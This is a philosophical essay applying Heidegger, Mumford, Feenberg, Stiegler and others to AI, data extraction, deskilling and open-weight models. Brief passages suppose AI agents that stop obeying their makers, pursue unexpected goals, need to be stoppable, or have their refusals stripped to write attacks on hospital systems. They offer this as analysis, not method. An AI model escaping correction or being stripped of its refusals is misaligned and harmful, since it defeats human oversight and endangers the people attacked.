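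Heidegger used Aristotle's four causes to work out what a means is, with a silver chalice as his example. The silver, the chalice's shape, the religious rite it will serve and the silversmith are each partly responsible for it. People now tend to count only the silversmith as a cause, because they think causing something means producing an effect. Heidegger held that the Greeks saw the four causes as together letting the chalice appear as what it is. He called this bringing-forth and counted a blossom opening as another case of it, although nobody makes it open.

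For Heidegger, making something is also a way of letting it show itself, which he called revealing. The rest of his essay depends on this idea. If he is right, every technology comes with a particular way that things appear to the people who live with it.

Modern technology reveals things too, but by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, whereas a mining company sees a stretch of land as a coal deposit. Peasants used to sow seed and watch over its growth, while the modern food industry seeks the largest yield from the soil at the lowest cost.

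Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply pressure to turn turbines, and a network sends the electricity wherever someone wants it. An old wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was, but the plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. Heidegger imagines someone objecting that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He answers that perhaps it is, but only as something for a tour group to inspect when the holiday industry sends one there.

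Heidegger used "standing reserve" for things that count only as stock on call. An airliner waiting on a runway looks like an ordinary object, but it counts as standing reserve because every part of it is ready for take-off. People can come close to the same condition. He described a forester who walks the same woodland path as his grandfather but now works, whether he knows it or not, for an industry that needs cellulose for paper. The paper goes to magazines, which supply the public with opinions. He also mentioned the talk of a clinic's "supply of patients". But he denied that people ever become mere stock, because they do the ordering.

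Enframing is Heidegger's name for what draws people into seeing everything this way. The German word, *Gestell*, ordinarily means a frame or rack, such as a bookrack. According to Heidegger, nobody chose enframing, because people do not control how the world shows up to them.

He also claimed that enframing is older than modern machines. Physicists in the seventeenth century already treated nature as a system of forces that they could calculate in advance, and power machinery came only in the later eighteenth century. These dates fit his claim, but they fit the ordinary view, that engineers applied the physics they had inherited, just as well. He called that view an illusion but offered no evidence that a historian could use to choose between the two.

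### The danger and the saving power

Heidegger thought the first danger was that people would regard themselves as standing reserve while believing they were lords of the earth. The second was that enframing would drive out every other way of seeing things. Nobody would then notice the loss, because noticing it requires one of those other ways of seeing. He wrote that the threat has already affected what people are, and that it does not come primarily from "potentially lethal machines".

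He then quoted the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, who wrote that where there is danger, the saving power also grows. Most dangers don't contain their own remedy, but the argument for this one is that someone who recognises enframing as one way of seeing things, and not simply as how things are, is no longer wholly caught in it. Heidegger hoped that art might help people do this, because the Greeks had used one word, *techne*, for both craft and fine art, but he admitted that no one could tell whether it would.

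### A web page becomes training data

Several well-known critics of the data business use language that resembles Heidegger's, but their arguments do not depend on his writing about technology. They are mainly about who takes what from whom and who gets rich. Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, argues that companies claim human experience as free raw material for predicting what people will do. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media, compare the taking of data with the colonial taking of land. Kate Crawford traces AI systems back to mines, warehouses and badly paid work.

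Heidegger's own account fits data extraction well. Suppose a gardener puts up a web page for her neighbours about pruning the village's old apple trees, and an AI company's software copies it along with billions of others. Heidegger's essay lists five things that happen to energy in modern technology, and something like each of them happens to the page.

| Heidegger's term | The Rhine | The gardener's page |
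|---|---|---|
| Unlocking | The dam captures the river's pressure | A program copies the text from the site |
| Transforming | Turbines and generators turn the pressure into electricity | Software strips out the photographs and cuts the text into tokens |
| Storing | The reservoir holds water until someone needs power | The company keeps the tokens, then trains a model on them |
| Distributing | The network carries the current to customers | The model answers questions from anyone with an account |
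| Switching about | Customers use the current for any purpose | Other firms build the answers into shopping apps, or train new models on them |

Enframing fits the second step best. The page matters to the company as a few hundred tokens among trillions, regardless of her neighbours and their trees, and another page of the same quality would do as well.

Heidegger's account fits worst at the first step, the copying of the page. Burning coal destroys it and damming a river changes its flow, but copying the gardener's page leaves it exactly as it was, and her neighbours can still read it. Heidegger could repeat his answer about the tour group, but it would be less convincing here because the neighbours aren't tourists. It would be more convincing if she started writing for the software, hoping that a model would recommend her nursery.

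Suppose the company now pays the gardener a fair price and she gladly agrees. A critic who objected to the taking would have little left to complain about, but Heidegger's concern would remain because the page would still be stock. Now suppose another gardener loves her essay and publishes it as his own. He has exploited her, but he hasn't treated the essay as interchangeable material. Enframing and exploitation often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

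### Two other misreadings

Heidegger wrote that machines are not cases of enframing, and neither are the man at the switchboard or the engineer in the drafting room. Some readers still think of enframing as something machines do. Sanderson, in a generally careful introduction, writes that Heidegger says a hydroelectric plant "enframes" the water, which is a natural shorthand. But on Heidegger's account, the engineers could design the plant because the river already appeared to them as a source of power. So nobody can find out whether an AI system "enframes" by examining its code.

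Heidegger did not call on people to reject technology, so a critic who wants to ban language models needs arguments other than his. He thought that people who "rebel helplessly against it" and those who push on with it blindly were caught in the same compulsion. He described enframing as something history sends to people, but never as a fate that compels them.

### Thomson and the wish to get the most for the least

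Iain Thomson, a philosopher at the University of New Mexico, gives the fullest recent account of what Heidegger means for AI in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). He sums up enframing as an "optimization imperative" to "get the most for the least", and traces it through two stages. In the first, philosophers from Descartes onwards separated the human mind from a world of objects, and people set out to master those objects. In the second, people applied the same methods to themselves and became one more thing to optimise. Thomson says Heidegger first recognised the second stage in the Nazis' murderous eugenics. This claim is striking because Heidegger remained a Nazi Party member until 1945, and his essay on technology doesn't mention eugenics.

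Thomson's own examples are easier to assess. He argues that if students see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, it is perfectly rational for them to have a chatbot write their essays. A university can buy software to catch them, but it will have to keep buying better software unless it persuades students that the work itself is worth doing. He also describes readers who order stories to suit their taste, starring themselves, and settle for writing that is about 70% as good as the best human work.

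The 70% figure is his guess, and his judgements about what AI can do have dated quickly. He concluded that superintelligent AI was nowhere in sight partly from conversations with ChatGPT-4, including some bad philosophy jokes, and models have improved greatly since then. But the worry about made-to-order stories would apply even if the stories became excellent, because someone who only reads what she asked for will seldom meet a book that changes what she wants.

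Thomson is more practical than Heidegger. Heidegger wrote that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and many readers have taken this as advice to do nothing. Thomson rejects that reading. In a footnote he compares the problem to an illness whose symptoms might kill the patient while doctors look for its cause. He concludes that people should work on particular problems as well as on enframing, and says Heidegger gave too little weight to the particular problems.

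He also thinks people can use devices against enframing. A microscope or a synthesiser can bring out something that nobody would otherwise have seen or heard, and he says that even a language model can help people examine their technological ambitions. This is more hopeful than the essay, in which Heidegger looks mainly to art, but it is still much closer to Heidegger than the work of the philosophers Yuk Hui and Byung-Chul Han, who have revised his account of technology.

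### Shakeri and the mathematics of machine learning

Heman Shakeri, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, looks for enframing inside the models. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) grants that current AI works, which avoids the predictions of failure that embarrassed Dreyfus, and asks what a model does to its material when it succeeds.

One of Shakeri's examples is attention, the transformer's way of relating tokens to one another. The model first gives every token a score. It then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

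weight of a token = *e*^(its score) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all the tokens

Suppose the model is processing "bank" in a sentence about a flood, and "river" scores 2, "flooded" scores 1 and "the" scores 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the score of "flooded" rises to 2, the weight of "river" falls to 0.47, although its own score hasn't changed. The weights always add up to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the others.

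Shakeri compares the softmax function to Heidegger's "challenging-forth", in which people demand that nature present itself in a form they can calculate. Every kind of significance has to appear as a number on a single scale. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that anyone is treating anything as stock, since a person straining to follow one voice at a party also attends less to the others. Shakeri calls the comparison an interpretation and denies that a softmax function literally is anything in Heidegger's philosophy. But finding enframing in a model's mathematics still departs from Heidegger, who located it in how things appear to people.

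A second example is more persuasive. Many models learn by minimising the average squared error of their predictions. Suppose half of a café's customers come at 8 in the morning and half at 6 in the evening. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is 1 in the afternoon, when the café is empty. Shakeri connects this to Heidegger's complaint that public life reduces everything to the average. Chatbots may have a milder version of this problem, since developers train them on the combined preferences of many anonymous raters. Shakeri thinks this gives them the bland voice of nobody in particular.

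Engineers know about the café problem and have models that can predict two peaks instead of one. Shakeri acknowledges this and lists methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, interpreting its decisions and making it fairer. A fairness method might minimise a model's errors while keeping the difference between its results for two groups of people within a set limit. Shakeri calls such methods valuable but says they all stay within enframing, because they improve calculation without asking whether to calculate at all. Fairness becomes a limit in an optimisation problem, and a designer can relax it to gain accuracy.

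This is a reasonable warning to a designer who thinks the number is enough to settle what justice requires. But if good and bad models are equally cases of enframing, no one can use the concept to choose between them.

Shakeri also argues that AI systems can't recognise when optimising is the wrong thing to do, because nothing matters to them. "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care," Shakeri concludes, which is close to Jonas's view of need. One example is a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients, without considering whether it should. As a claim about performance, this is already doubtful, since current language models readily explain what is wrong with such a program. If Shakeri means only that the model has no stake in the explanation, no test could refute that, as with Dreyfus's claim about understanding.

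Shakeri's argument about people is stronger. A manager who uses an algorithm to schedule her staff may do everything correctly and still feel that something is badly wrong, and that unease can lead her to stop. If the company replaces her with a program, it may get the same schedules but lose the person who was uneasy about them.

### Whether alignment is the will to mastery

Near the start of the essay, Heidegger writes that people who regard technology as a means try to master it, because everything seems to depend on handling it properly. This wish becomes more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control". Towards the end, he adds that people who go on thinking of technology as an instrument remain "held fast in the will to master it".

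In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Heidegger wrote that the will to mastery becomes more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. This describes the growth of AI safety rather well, since researchers have worked harder on ways to test, monitor and correct models as the models have become more capable. Some readers infer that alignment research is itself enframing. They argue that alignment tries to keep a powerful technology under control, that this is what Heidegger meant by the will to mastery, and that such a will keeps people inside enframing.

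*The Age of AI*, by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, argues that people should shape the future of AI with their values. Thomson answers that a large part of the problem is the belief that people can control the future by imposing values on it. Shakeri objects that turning values into targets makes them one more resource to maximise.

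This argument has some merit. A perfectly aligned agent would be ideal standing reserve, always ready to do whatever its user wanted. Alignment work also helps to sell AI, because customers prefer a model that follows instructions. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1962) wrote that technology keeps looking like a means in human hands while people are in fact ordered to assist it. That might describe a researcher who joined a laboratory to make AI safe and has spent a year making its product more obedient.

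But the passage is about why people want control and doesn't show that they could do without it. A driver's wish for good brakes may express a will to mastery, but the lorry still needs them. Thomson himself finds it plausible that a future AI system could devise surprising intermediate goals to reach the ones its makers gave it. If so, somebody has to be able to stop it, whatever their attitude to technology.

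Not all of AI safety aims at mastery, either. In March 2023 nearly 35,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thomson discusses the letter as a sign of growing anxiety about technology. It is also a request not to build a technology, which is hard to describe as the will to master it.

Shakeri instead calls the alignment problem a pseudo-problem. He argues that AI is equipment, like a hammer, so engineers don't need to teach it values and should calibrate it until it reliably serves the person responsible for using it. But this is what alignment ordinarily means, so Shakeri has only renamed the problem. The hammer example comes from *Being and Time* and fits poorly with the later essay, in which Heidegger warns against being satisfied with the idea of technology as an instrument. A hammer is also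 a poor model for an agent that can take a hundred steps between instructions.

### Releasement and the decision to deploy

The most practical objection to criticism based on enframing is that it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use a particular system. Suppose a hospital is considering two versions of a program that ranks emergency patients, one by how ill they are and the other by how much they will cost. Both turn patients into entries in a queue, and so does a nurse with a paper checklist. Someone who knows only that all three are examples of enframing has no reason to prefer any of them.

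Heidegger's followers answer with another of his ideas, *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as releasement. In a 1955 speech, Heidegger described it as saying both yes and no to technical devices, using them while refusing to let them dominate. Shakeri explains it as the capacity to step back from technological willing and use technology without being consumed by its logic. For data scientists, Shakeri says, this could mean keeping some distance from a model's picture of the world, treating its scores as tools rather than as the truth, and recognising when not to deploy a system that works.

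This makes it respectable for engineers to say no, when they may otherwise feel that they should launch a system because it works. Shakeri wants courses to teach cases where it was a mistake to optimise at all, such as scoring human worth as a risk. The hospital could learn from such cases to reject the program that ranks patients by cost.

Releasement gives the hospital no guidance on the other program, which might save lives. Shakeri's rule does. Under it, a person must always make any decision with moral weight or irreversible consequences, because such decisions need a being who can suffer the consequences of being wrong. The rule is definite, but the reason for it is faulty. If an emergency doctor misjudges a patient, the patient suffers most. But the doctor can answer for the decision, which was Weizenbaum's point about "what the machine says". That is a better reason for keeping her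 in charge, and it doesn't depend on enframing.

Advocates of releasement also tend to overlook that people can refuse a device only if they can switch it off. If the hospital dismisses its triage nurses and can no longer run its emergency department without the program, a change of attitude won't restore that choice. Engineers who work to keep AI systems correctable and managers who keep enough trained nurses are protecting the ability to refuse, even if they have never questioned the urge to optimise.

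## 1967 to 2026: Mumford's megamachine and the scale of the AI industry

A hospital can keep enough nurses to manage without its triage program, but it must then pay people whose work the program already does. Mumford thought societies rarely made that kind of sacrifice, because the system they depended on also gave them things they wanted. He called this arrangement a bribe. The idea fits AI more easily than his better-known megamachine, an organisation built out of people.

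### A machine with human parts

Mumford argued in *The First Megamachine* (1966) that the kings of Egypt and Mesopotamia invented the first large machine some five thousand years ago. He thought archaeologists had missed it because all its parts were people and it existed only while they obeyed. He meant "machine" literally and took his definition from the engineer Franz Reuleaux, for whom a machine was a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that transmits motion and does work under human control.

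A pyramid crew meets that definition. The haulers, masons and overseers each had a narrow task and no say in the rest. They worked without the wheel, the pulley or the screw, yet the sides of the Great Pyramid's base, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches.

To run this machine, the king needed priests, who kept the calendar, interpreted the sky and vouched for his divinity. They had to keep their knowledge secret, because people who could check it would have noticed the mistakes. The king also needed officials to carry his orders to people who never saw him, and Mumford thought a good official added nothing of his own to the order. The army was a similar machine that destroyed things instead of building them.

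The megamachine depended on belief in the king and stopped when that belief failed. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, Mumford (1967) thought one idea had outlived it, the "myth" that the machine is irresistible but ultimately beneficial to anyone who does not oppose it.

In the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) claimed that the United States had rebuilt the megamachine during the Second World War, with the president as king and a secret group of scientists as priests. He thought the threat of war then held it together, since organisations that would otherwise act independently will cooperate against an enemy.

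### The bribe

Mumford had already described the ancient and modern systems in a short essay, *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964), though he did not yet use the word "megamachine". By "technics" he meant tools together with the skills and organisation that go with them. He argued that two kinds had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Democratic technics is small in scale and directed by the farmer or craftsman who uses it, even when it includes machines. It is weak but widespread, and it recovers easily from disaster. Authoritarian technics is centralised and immensely powerful, but unstable.

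Size is a poor guide to who is in charge, though. A landowner could bully the six labourers on a small farm, while an enormous national health service answers to voters.

The essay is best on why modern people put up with the authoritarian kind. Ancient kings relied on force, but the modern system, Mumford wrote, had accepted one democratic principle, that everyone should have a share of the goods. It offered food, transport, medicine and entertainment on a scale earlier ruling classes could hardly have imagined. In return, people had to want only what the system provided and take all of it, in the amounts it required. He called this a "magnificent bribe", and later the megatechnic bribe.

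Mumford thought the system's goods were real. He wanted people to cut the system back until they could again do things differently, for example by redesigning cities for walkers instead of adding roads for more cars. He would therefore have asked whether people who find a chatbot useful can still manage without it.

### From bribe to blackmail

The historian of technology Zachary Loeb thinks the bribe has succeeded and given way to what he calls megatechnic blackmail. His examples are smartphones and social media. People joined Facebook because it offered something pleasant, but many who came to dislike it stayed because their friends were there and they would have missed the news and invitations. Loeb adds that leaving may be a privilege, open mainly to people who can bear the loss.

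"Blackmail" suggests a blackmailer, but here there usually isn't one. Reluctant Facebook users face a penalty for leaving because everyone else uses the site, and that penalty is harder to fight because no one person imposes it.

Loeb's mechanism needs some adjustment for AI, because a person who stops using a chatbot doesn't lose touch with her friends. But suppose a translator refuses to use AI while her competitors use it to finish the same job in a third of the time. Prices fall, and she can either use the software or earn much less. This market pressure can affect even people who never accepted the bribe. She may choose between several companies' models, but Loeb would answer that this choice doesn't make her able to refuse AI.

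### AI note-takers in medicine

AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the notes, are a good example of Mumford's bribe because doctors want them. Brosnahan (2025) argues in *Totalitarian Technics* that such software will nevertheless draw medicine further into the megamachine.

Brosnahan combines Mumford's ideas with those of the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who argues that the brain's left hemisphere attends narrowly to the world in order to grasp and control it, while the right takes in the whole situation. Brosnahan thinks technology embodies the left hemisphere's kind of attention. An AI scribe turns a conversation into data and loses the patient's tone, gestures and silences, so it strengthens the habits of measurement that produced the paperwork. Brosnahan concludes that technology tends by its nature towards the totalitarian, a bleaker view than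 Mumford's.

Brosnahan has no data of his own, and the data he cites mostly favour the scribes. They come from a 2025 report by Tierney and colleagues covering a year and more than 2.5 million uses, in which 84% of the doctors and 56% of the patients reported a positive experience. Nearly half the patients felt that the doctor looked at the screen less, and almost 40% said the doctor talked with them for longer than usual. Brosnahan grants that these last results may be meaningful, but he regards time saved and notes written as the megamachine's own measures.

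Doctors who used the scribes saved about 15,700 hours over 2.5 million uses compared with those who did not, or about 23 seconds per use. Some doctors will have saved far more than others, but the average is too small to transform a consultation or for a manager to fill with another patient.

Brosnahan's most useful claim is that hospitals will take back whatever time the scribes free. A hospital could check this by comparing the length of appointments and the number of patients each doctor sees before and after it introduces the software. It could do this, and act on the result, without a theory of the brain's hemispheres.

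He also cites a 1997 study in which family doctors who had never been sued spent 18.3 minutes on a visit, against 15.0 for doctors who had faced claims. The doctors without claims joked more and asked more often for the patient's opinion. Brosnahan uses the study to show how much a doctor's way of talking matters. But if a scribe lets doctors look up from the keyboard, the study supports using one.

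### The myth of the machine in popular writing

Other writers have drawn more on Mumford's idea of the myth of the machine than on the megamachine itself. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, applies the myth to AI in the magazine Compact. He starts from a speech by Eric Schmidt, who compared AI development to passing through the eye of a needle to reach a "promised land" without killing everybody on the way. McGlynn argues that AI optimists and pessimists disagree about the odds of getting through but share a faith that something wonderful lies on the other side.

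He is right that organisations worried about AI often promise to keep its benefits while reducing its risks, as if the benefits were natural and the harms were accidents. But Mumford's myth is that the machine is irresistible and that it is good for those who go along with it. Someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone hardly accepts the second claim, and people who campaign for a pause reject the first as well.

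McGlynn ends with Mumford's assurance that the gates of the "technocratic prison" will open as soon as people choose to walk out. That was a reasonable claim about kings, whose power depended on belief, but it is less true of a firm or a country that would fall behind its competitors if it walked out alone.

The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth gives these ideas their broadest form in *Against the Machine* (2025). The Washington Free Beacon's *Witness to the Great Unsettling* reports that he quotes Mumford's account of the myth and, like Mumford, rejects the idea that the machine is inevitable. Kingsnorth joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021, and Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* explains that he identifies the Machine with the Antichrist, which he understands as a system, not a person. Andrew Edgar (2026), in *Book Review*, summarises Kingsnorth's complaint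 as being that science, self, sex and screen have replaced past, people, place and prayer.

Mumford's megamachine had officials, budgets and an approximate starting date, whereas Kingsnorth's Machine takes in cities, consumerism, economic growth and transgender surgery. Edgar thinks Kingsnorth exaggerates, for example by implying that city dwellers are all miserable, and finds him insensitive about transgender people. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* calls his critique "frustratingly broad", but adds that this doesn't make it wrong. The breadth does make it hard to use, because a concept that covers AI, railways and electric light won't help a reader judge whether AI differs from the other two.

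### Pyramids and data centres

Mumford estimated that the pyramid builders numbered 100,000 men and together produced 10,000 horsepower, or about 7.5 megawatts. The figure of 100,000 goes back to the Greek historian Herodotus, and archaeologists now think a few tens of thousands more likely. Companies are building AI data centres that each draw a gigawatt, roughly the power of 130 crews of the size Mumford described, or 13 million men.

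Mumford also wrote that the American atomic programme had cost 35 billion dollars in twenty years, very roughly 400 billion in today's dollars. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested about as much in 2025 alone, largely in data centres, though not all of it was for AI. He added that the programme had cost more than the whole American military effort in the Second World War, which is wrong by a wide margin, since the war cost the United States around 300 billion dollars at the time.

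The AI industry is large enough to be a megamachine, but it is less clear that it has the right structure. The pharaoh had no competitors inside Egypt, while several companies in the United States and China compete to train the best models, and customers can switch between them. Control is more concentrated in the supply chain, because nearly all of these companies depend on one manufacturer in Taiwan for advanced chips. The laboratories also have something like a priesthood, a small number of researchers who know how the strongest models are made and are not allowed to tell others.

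Mumford could reply that a modern megamachine needs no king, because authority lies in the system and even its managers are trapped. That account fits an industry whose leaders say they would like to slow down but can't. But the reply also makes the theory very hard to refute, since an organisation with a ruler and a market without one both count as evidence for it.

Mumford attributed the trap to an irrational compulsion to extend control, and Swer (2004) argues in *Technics and (para)praxis* that Freud's ideas were fundamental to Mumford's views on technology and society. Some executives may well have such a compulsion, but Dafoe's explanation, the fear of falling behind a rival, accounts for the spending just as well.

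Like pyramids, data centres have to stand somewhere, which also matters for their opponents. They need land, water and electricity that other people want too. According to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore thinks the fight over data centres may be where the machine stops.

### A king who doesn't need subjects

The analogy is weakest on the need for human labour, which is the strongest part of Mumford's history. His first megamachine needed thousands of obedient people, so disobedience was always a threat to it. A modern data centre needs many builders, but once it is running, a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand people can look after it.

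Mumford contradicted himself on whether automation still needs people. In 1964 he wrote that it had at last freed the system from workers who were "still human enough to harbor purposes" of their own. Two years later he insisted that people were essential even to automation, and that computers merely hid them. The later remark described the 1960s better, because every automatic factory then relied on programmers, clerks and repairmen. AI agents now do much of the programming and some of the clerical work, so his earlier statement is closer to the truth today than when he made it.

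Suppose a government minister orders a benefits office to stop paying a group of people who are legally entitled to the money. In an office of clerks, some will refuse, some will be slow, and one may call a journalist. If AI agents do the clerks' work, the minister needs only the cooperation of whoever instructs the agents. Developers can train agents to refuse unlawful orders, but then people's protection depends on the developers' choices rather than the consciences of a hundred clerks.

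If rulers hand out goods as a bribe for people's work and obedience, they also have less reason to continue once machines supply both. Writers on gradual disempowerment have since developed this point at length.

Mumford also assumed that a machine without human parts would do as it was told. A misaligned AI agent does not, and its goals may be harder to make sense of than those of a corrupt Egyptian official, who wanted things his king could understand, such as grain or a better tomb. Mumford did not consider the problem of a king with a million such agents as servants.

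### Open-weight models as democratic technics

A company that releases an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Mumford noted that the Egyptian writer Ipuwer was shocked when rebels exposed the secrets of the temple. Publishing a model's weights exposes the AI laboratories' secrets in a similar way, which raises the question of whether it gives people a democratic technics.

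A small clinic illustrates the case for running open models locally. If it rents an AI scribe, the supplier can raise the price, change the model overnight or withdraw it. If it runs an open model on its own machine, it can keep the version it trusts, change the form of the notes and keep the recordings in the building. Thousands of clinics could do the same, each in its own way, and no single failure would stop them all. Mumford admired this sort of durability in village crafts.

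But the clinic can't make the model. Training a strong one takes a large company and a great deal of computing power, and that company can decide not to publish the next one. A village potter knew how to make another pot, whereas the clinic's staff don't know how their model works, and its makers don't know in any detail either. Loeb expects that Mumford would have seen even the personal computer as a democratic-looking gadget that bribed people into an authoritarian system, and quotes Mumford's remark that there is no "mechanical cure for this mechanical disease".

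Mumford defined democracy as giving "final authority to the whole, rather than the part", so a community must be able to overrule any group within it. This raises a harder problem, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. If someone strips out the model's refusals and uses it to write attacks on hospital computers, voters can punish the attacker but can't withdraw the model. A company that rents out its model can withdraw it, and a government can order the company to do so.

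Open weights therefore give users more independence from the companies and the public less authority over both. That trade-off is good for a model that writes up medical notes but would be very bad for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Mumford's two categories don't distinguish these cases, because he sorted technologies by who directs them and not by how much damage one user can do.

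## 1979 to 2026: philosophers who extend the tradition to AI

Mumford sorted technologies into democratic and authoritarian kinds. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks people can often change a technology from one kind to the other by redesigning it.

Feenberg studied under Herbert Marcuse, a former student of Heidegger's, and in *Questioning Technology* (1999) he kept half of Heidegger's account, the idea that people make something technical by removing it from its surroundings and reducing it to what they can use, as a logger reduces a tree to timber. Feenberg added that someone then has to build the timber into a house, for particular people and under particular laws, and that those people can argue for a different design at that stage. He thinks Heidegger and Ellul mistook the first stage for the whole of technology.

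His best example is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of Americans before Congress imposed strict safety rules in 1852. Later engineers built to the rules and stopped thinking of boiler safety as a political demand. Doctors and patients could similarly insist on AI scribes that mark every phrase they may have transcribed wrongly, and in time people might come to see this as part of what a scribe is.

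However, engineers in 1852 already knew how to make a boiler stronger, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably safe. Voters can therefore demand safe models that nobody can yet build.

### Stiegler and the knowledge people hand over

Feenberg assumes that people know enough about a technology to ask for a better one. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) worried that using the technology would make them lose this knowledge. He took up philosophy while serving five years in prison for bank robbery. *Too Soon / Too Late* (Ross, 2024) discusses a little-known text in which Stiegler described prison as a place that frees up time.

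Marx argued that a weaver who goes to work at a power loom loses his craft to the machine. Stiegler extended this loss, which he called proletarianization, to anyone who hands knowledge over to a device. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he dated a new stage of it to the spread of the World Wide Web from 1993 and called the result "systemic stupidity". In a 2015 lecture at Durham, Stiegler (2018) also argued that algorithmic automation would end the arrangement by which wages spread the gains from higher productivity.

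In a 2018 lecture in Shanghai, Stiegler (2023) also changed what he took from Heidegger. He kept the idea that people can grasp things "as such", but argued that they owe this ability to their artefacts. Cave paintings, writing and calculating machines store experience outside the body, and each generation learns to think by absorbing this stored experience. He concluded that all human thinking is artificial and that AI continues a very old process.

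This is why Stiegler treated AI as a *pharmakon*, Plato's word for a drug that can cure or poison. Plato's example was writing, which preserves knowledge but lets people stop exercising their memories. Stiegler said automation is poisonous when it destroys knowledge, but he thought people could use the same algorithms to help communities deliberate. He was involved in a project to try this in Plaine Commune, a group of suburbs north of Paris. Alombert (2025), in *Pharmacologie de l'« intelligence artificielle »*, applies the idea of the *pharmakon* to current AI.

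If a law firm has an AI model draft its contracts, the firm loses nothing this year, because its partners learned to spot bad clauses by drafting bad ones when they were young. In twenty years, its partners will be people who never had that practice.

### Studies of lost skill

Researchers have begun to test whether people who work with AI lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients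 after.

The study had no control group, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been hurried. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than before the clinics adopted it, which lost skill alone wouldn't explain.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with a randomly chosen half using an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, although better programmers may ask more questions. This experiment tested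 how well people learned new skills in one session, whereas the Polish study was about skills people already had.

An experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey bears on both Feenberg's and Stiegler's arguments. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. These students did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Another group had a chatbot that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about as well in the exam. The redesign removed nearly all the harm, as Feenberg would have hoped, but the students' gains in practice did not improve their exam results.

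*Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Alombert in La Grande Conversation about dependence on AI, links to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, against about 11% of the others. This is weak evidence of lost skill, since people have little reason to remember a sentence they didn't write.

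### Vallor and Coeckelbergh on moral skill and the mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people could lose moral skills in the same way. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she starts from Aristotle's view that people become fair or patient by practice. Nurses learn compassion partly by sitting with frightened patients, so they get less practice if a machine does the comforting. Weizenbaum had mostly worried about the person affected by a machine's decision, and Vallor also considers the effect on the person who handed the decision over.

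For example, a manager who has to dismiss someone can ask a chatbot to write the message, and it may well be kinder than the one she would have written. But she skips the half-hour of looking for the words, when she might have wondered whether to dismiss him at all. The evidence here is much thinner than for colonoscopies, partly because no measure of compassion is as clear as the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma.

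In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor argues that AI models reflect the recorded past and that people mistake the reflection for advice about the future. If a bank trains a lending program on forty years of its own decisions, the program will favour people who resemble earlier borrowers. The loans it recommends then become the data for the next version.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, makes a related argument in *Time Machines* (2021). He treats AI as a kind of narrator that arranges data about people's pasts into a story that affects what they can do next. For example, a bank that uses AI may refuse someone a loan because other people in her district defaulted years ago. Coeckelbergh shares Heidegger's view that technology changes how the world appears to people, but he pays more attention to language and stories, drawing on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur.

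The mirror is a good metaphor for lending, where past decisions set the standard, but it works less well where a program can check its own answers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and beat the program that had defeated one of the world's best players. Developers now also train language models partly by trial and error, so the models can learn methods that nobody wrote down.

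### Han and the missing mood

Byung-Chul Han, who was born in Seoul and lives in Berlin, thinks no amount of training could make a machine think. He wrote his dissertation on Heidegger at Freiburg, according to The New Atlantis' *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?*. In *Não-coisas*, the Portuguese translation of his book *Undinge*, Han (2022) relies on Heidegger's view that a mood opens up the world as a whole before anyone attends to a particular thing in it. Plato's thinking began in wonder and Descartes's in doubt. Han concludes that a machine can't think because nothing moves it, or because "it cannot get goosebumps," as he puts it in *the idiots revolution* (2023).

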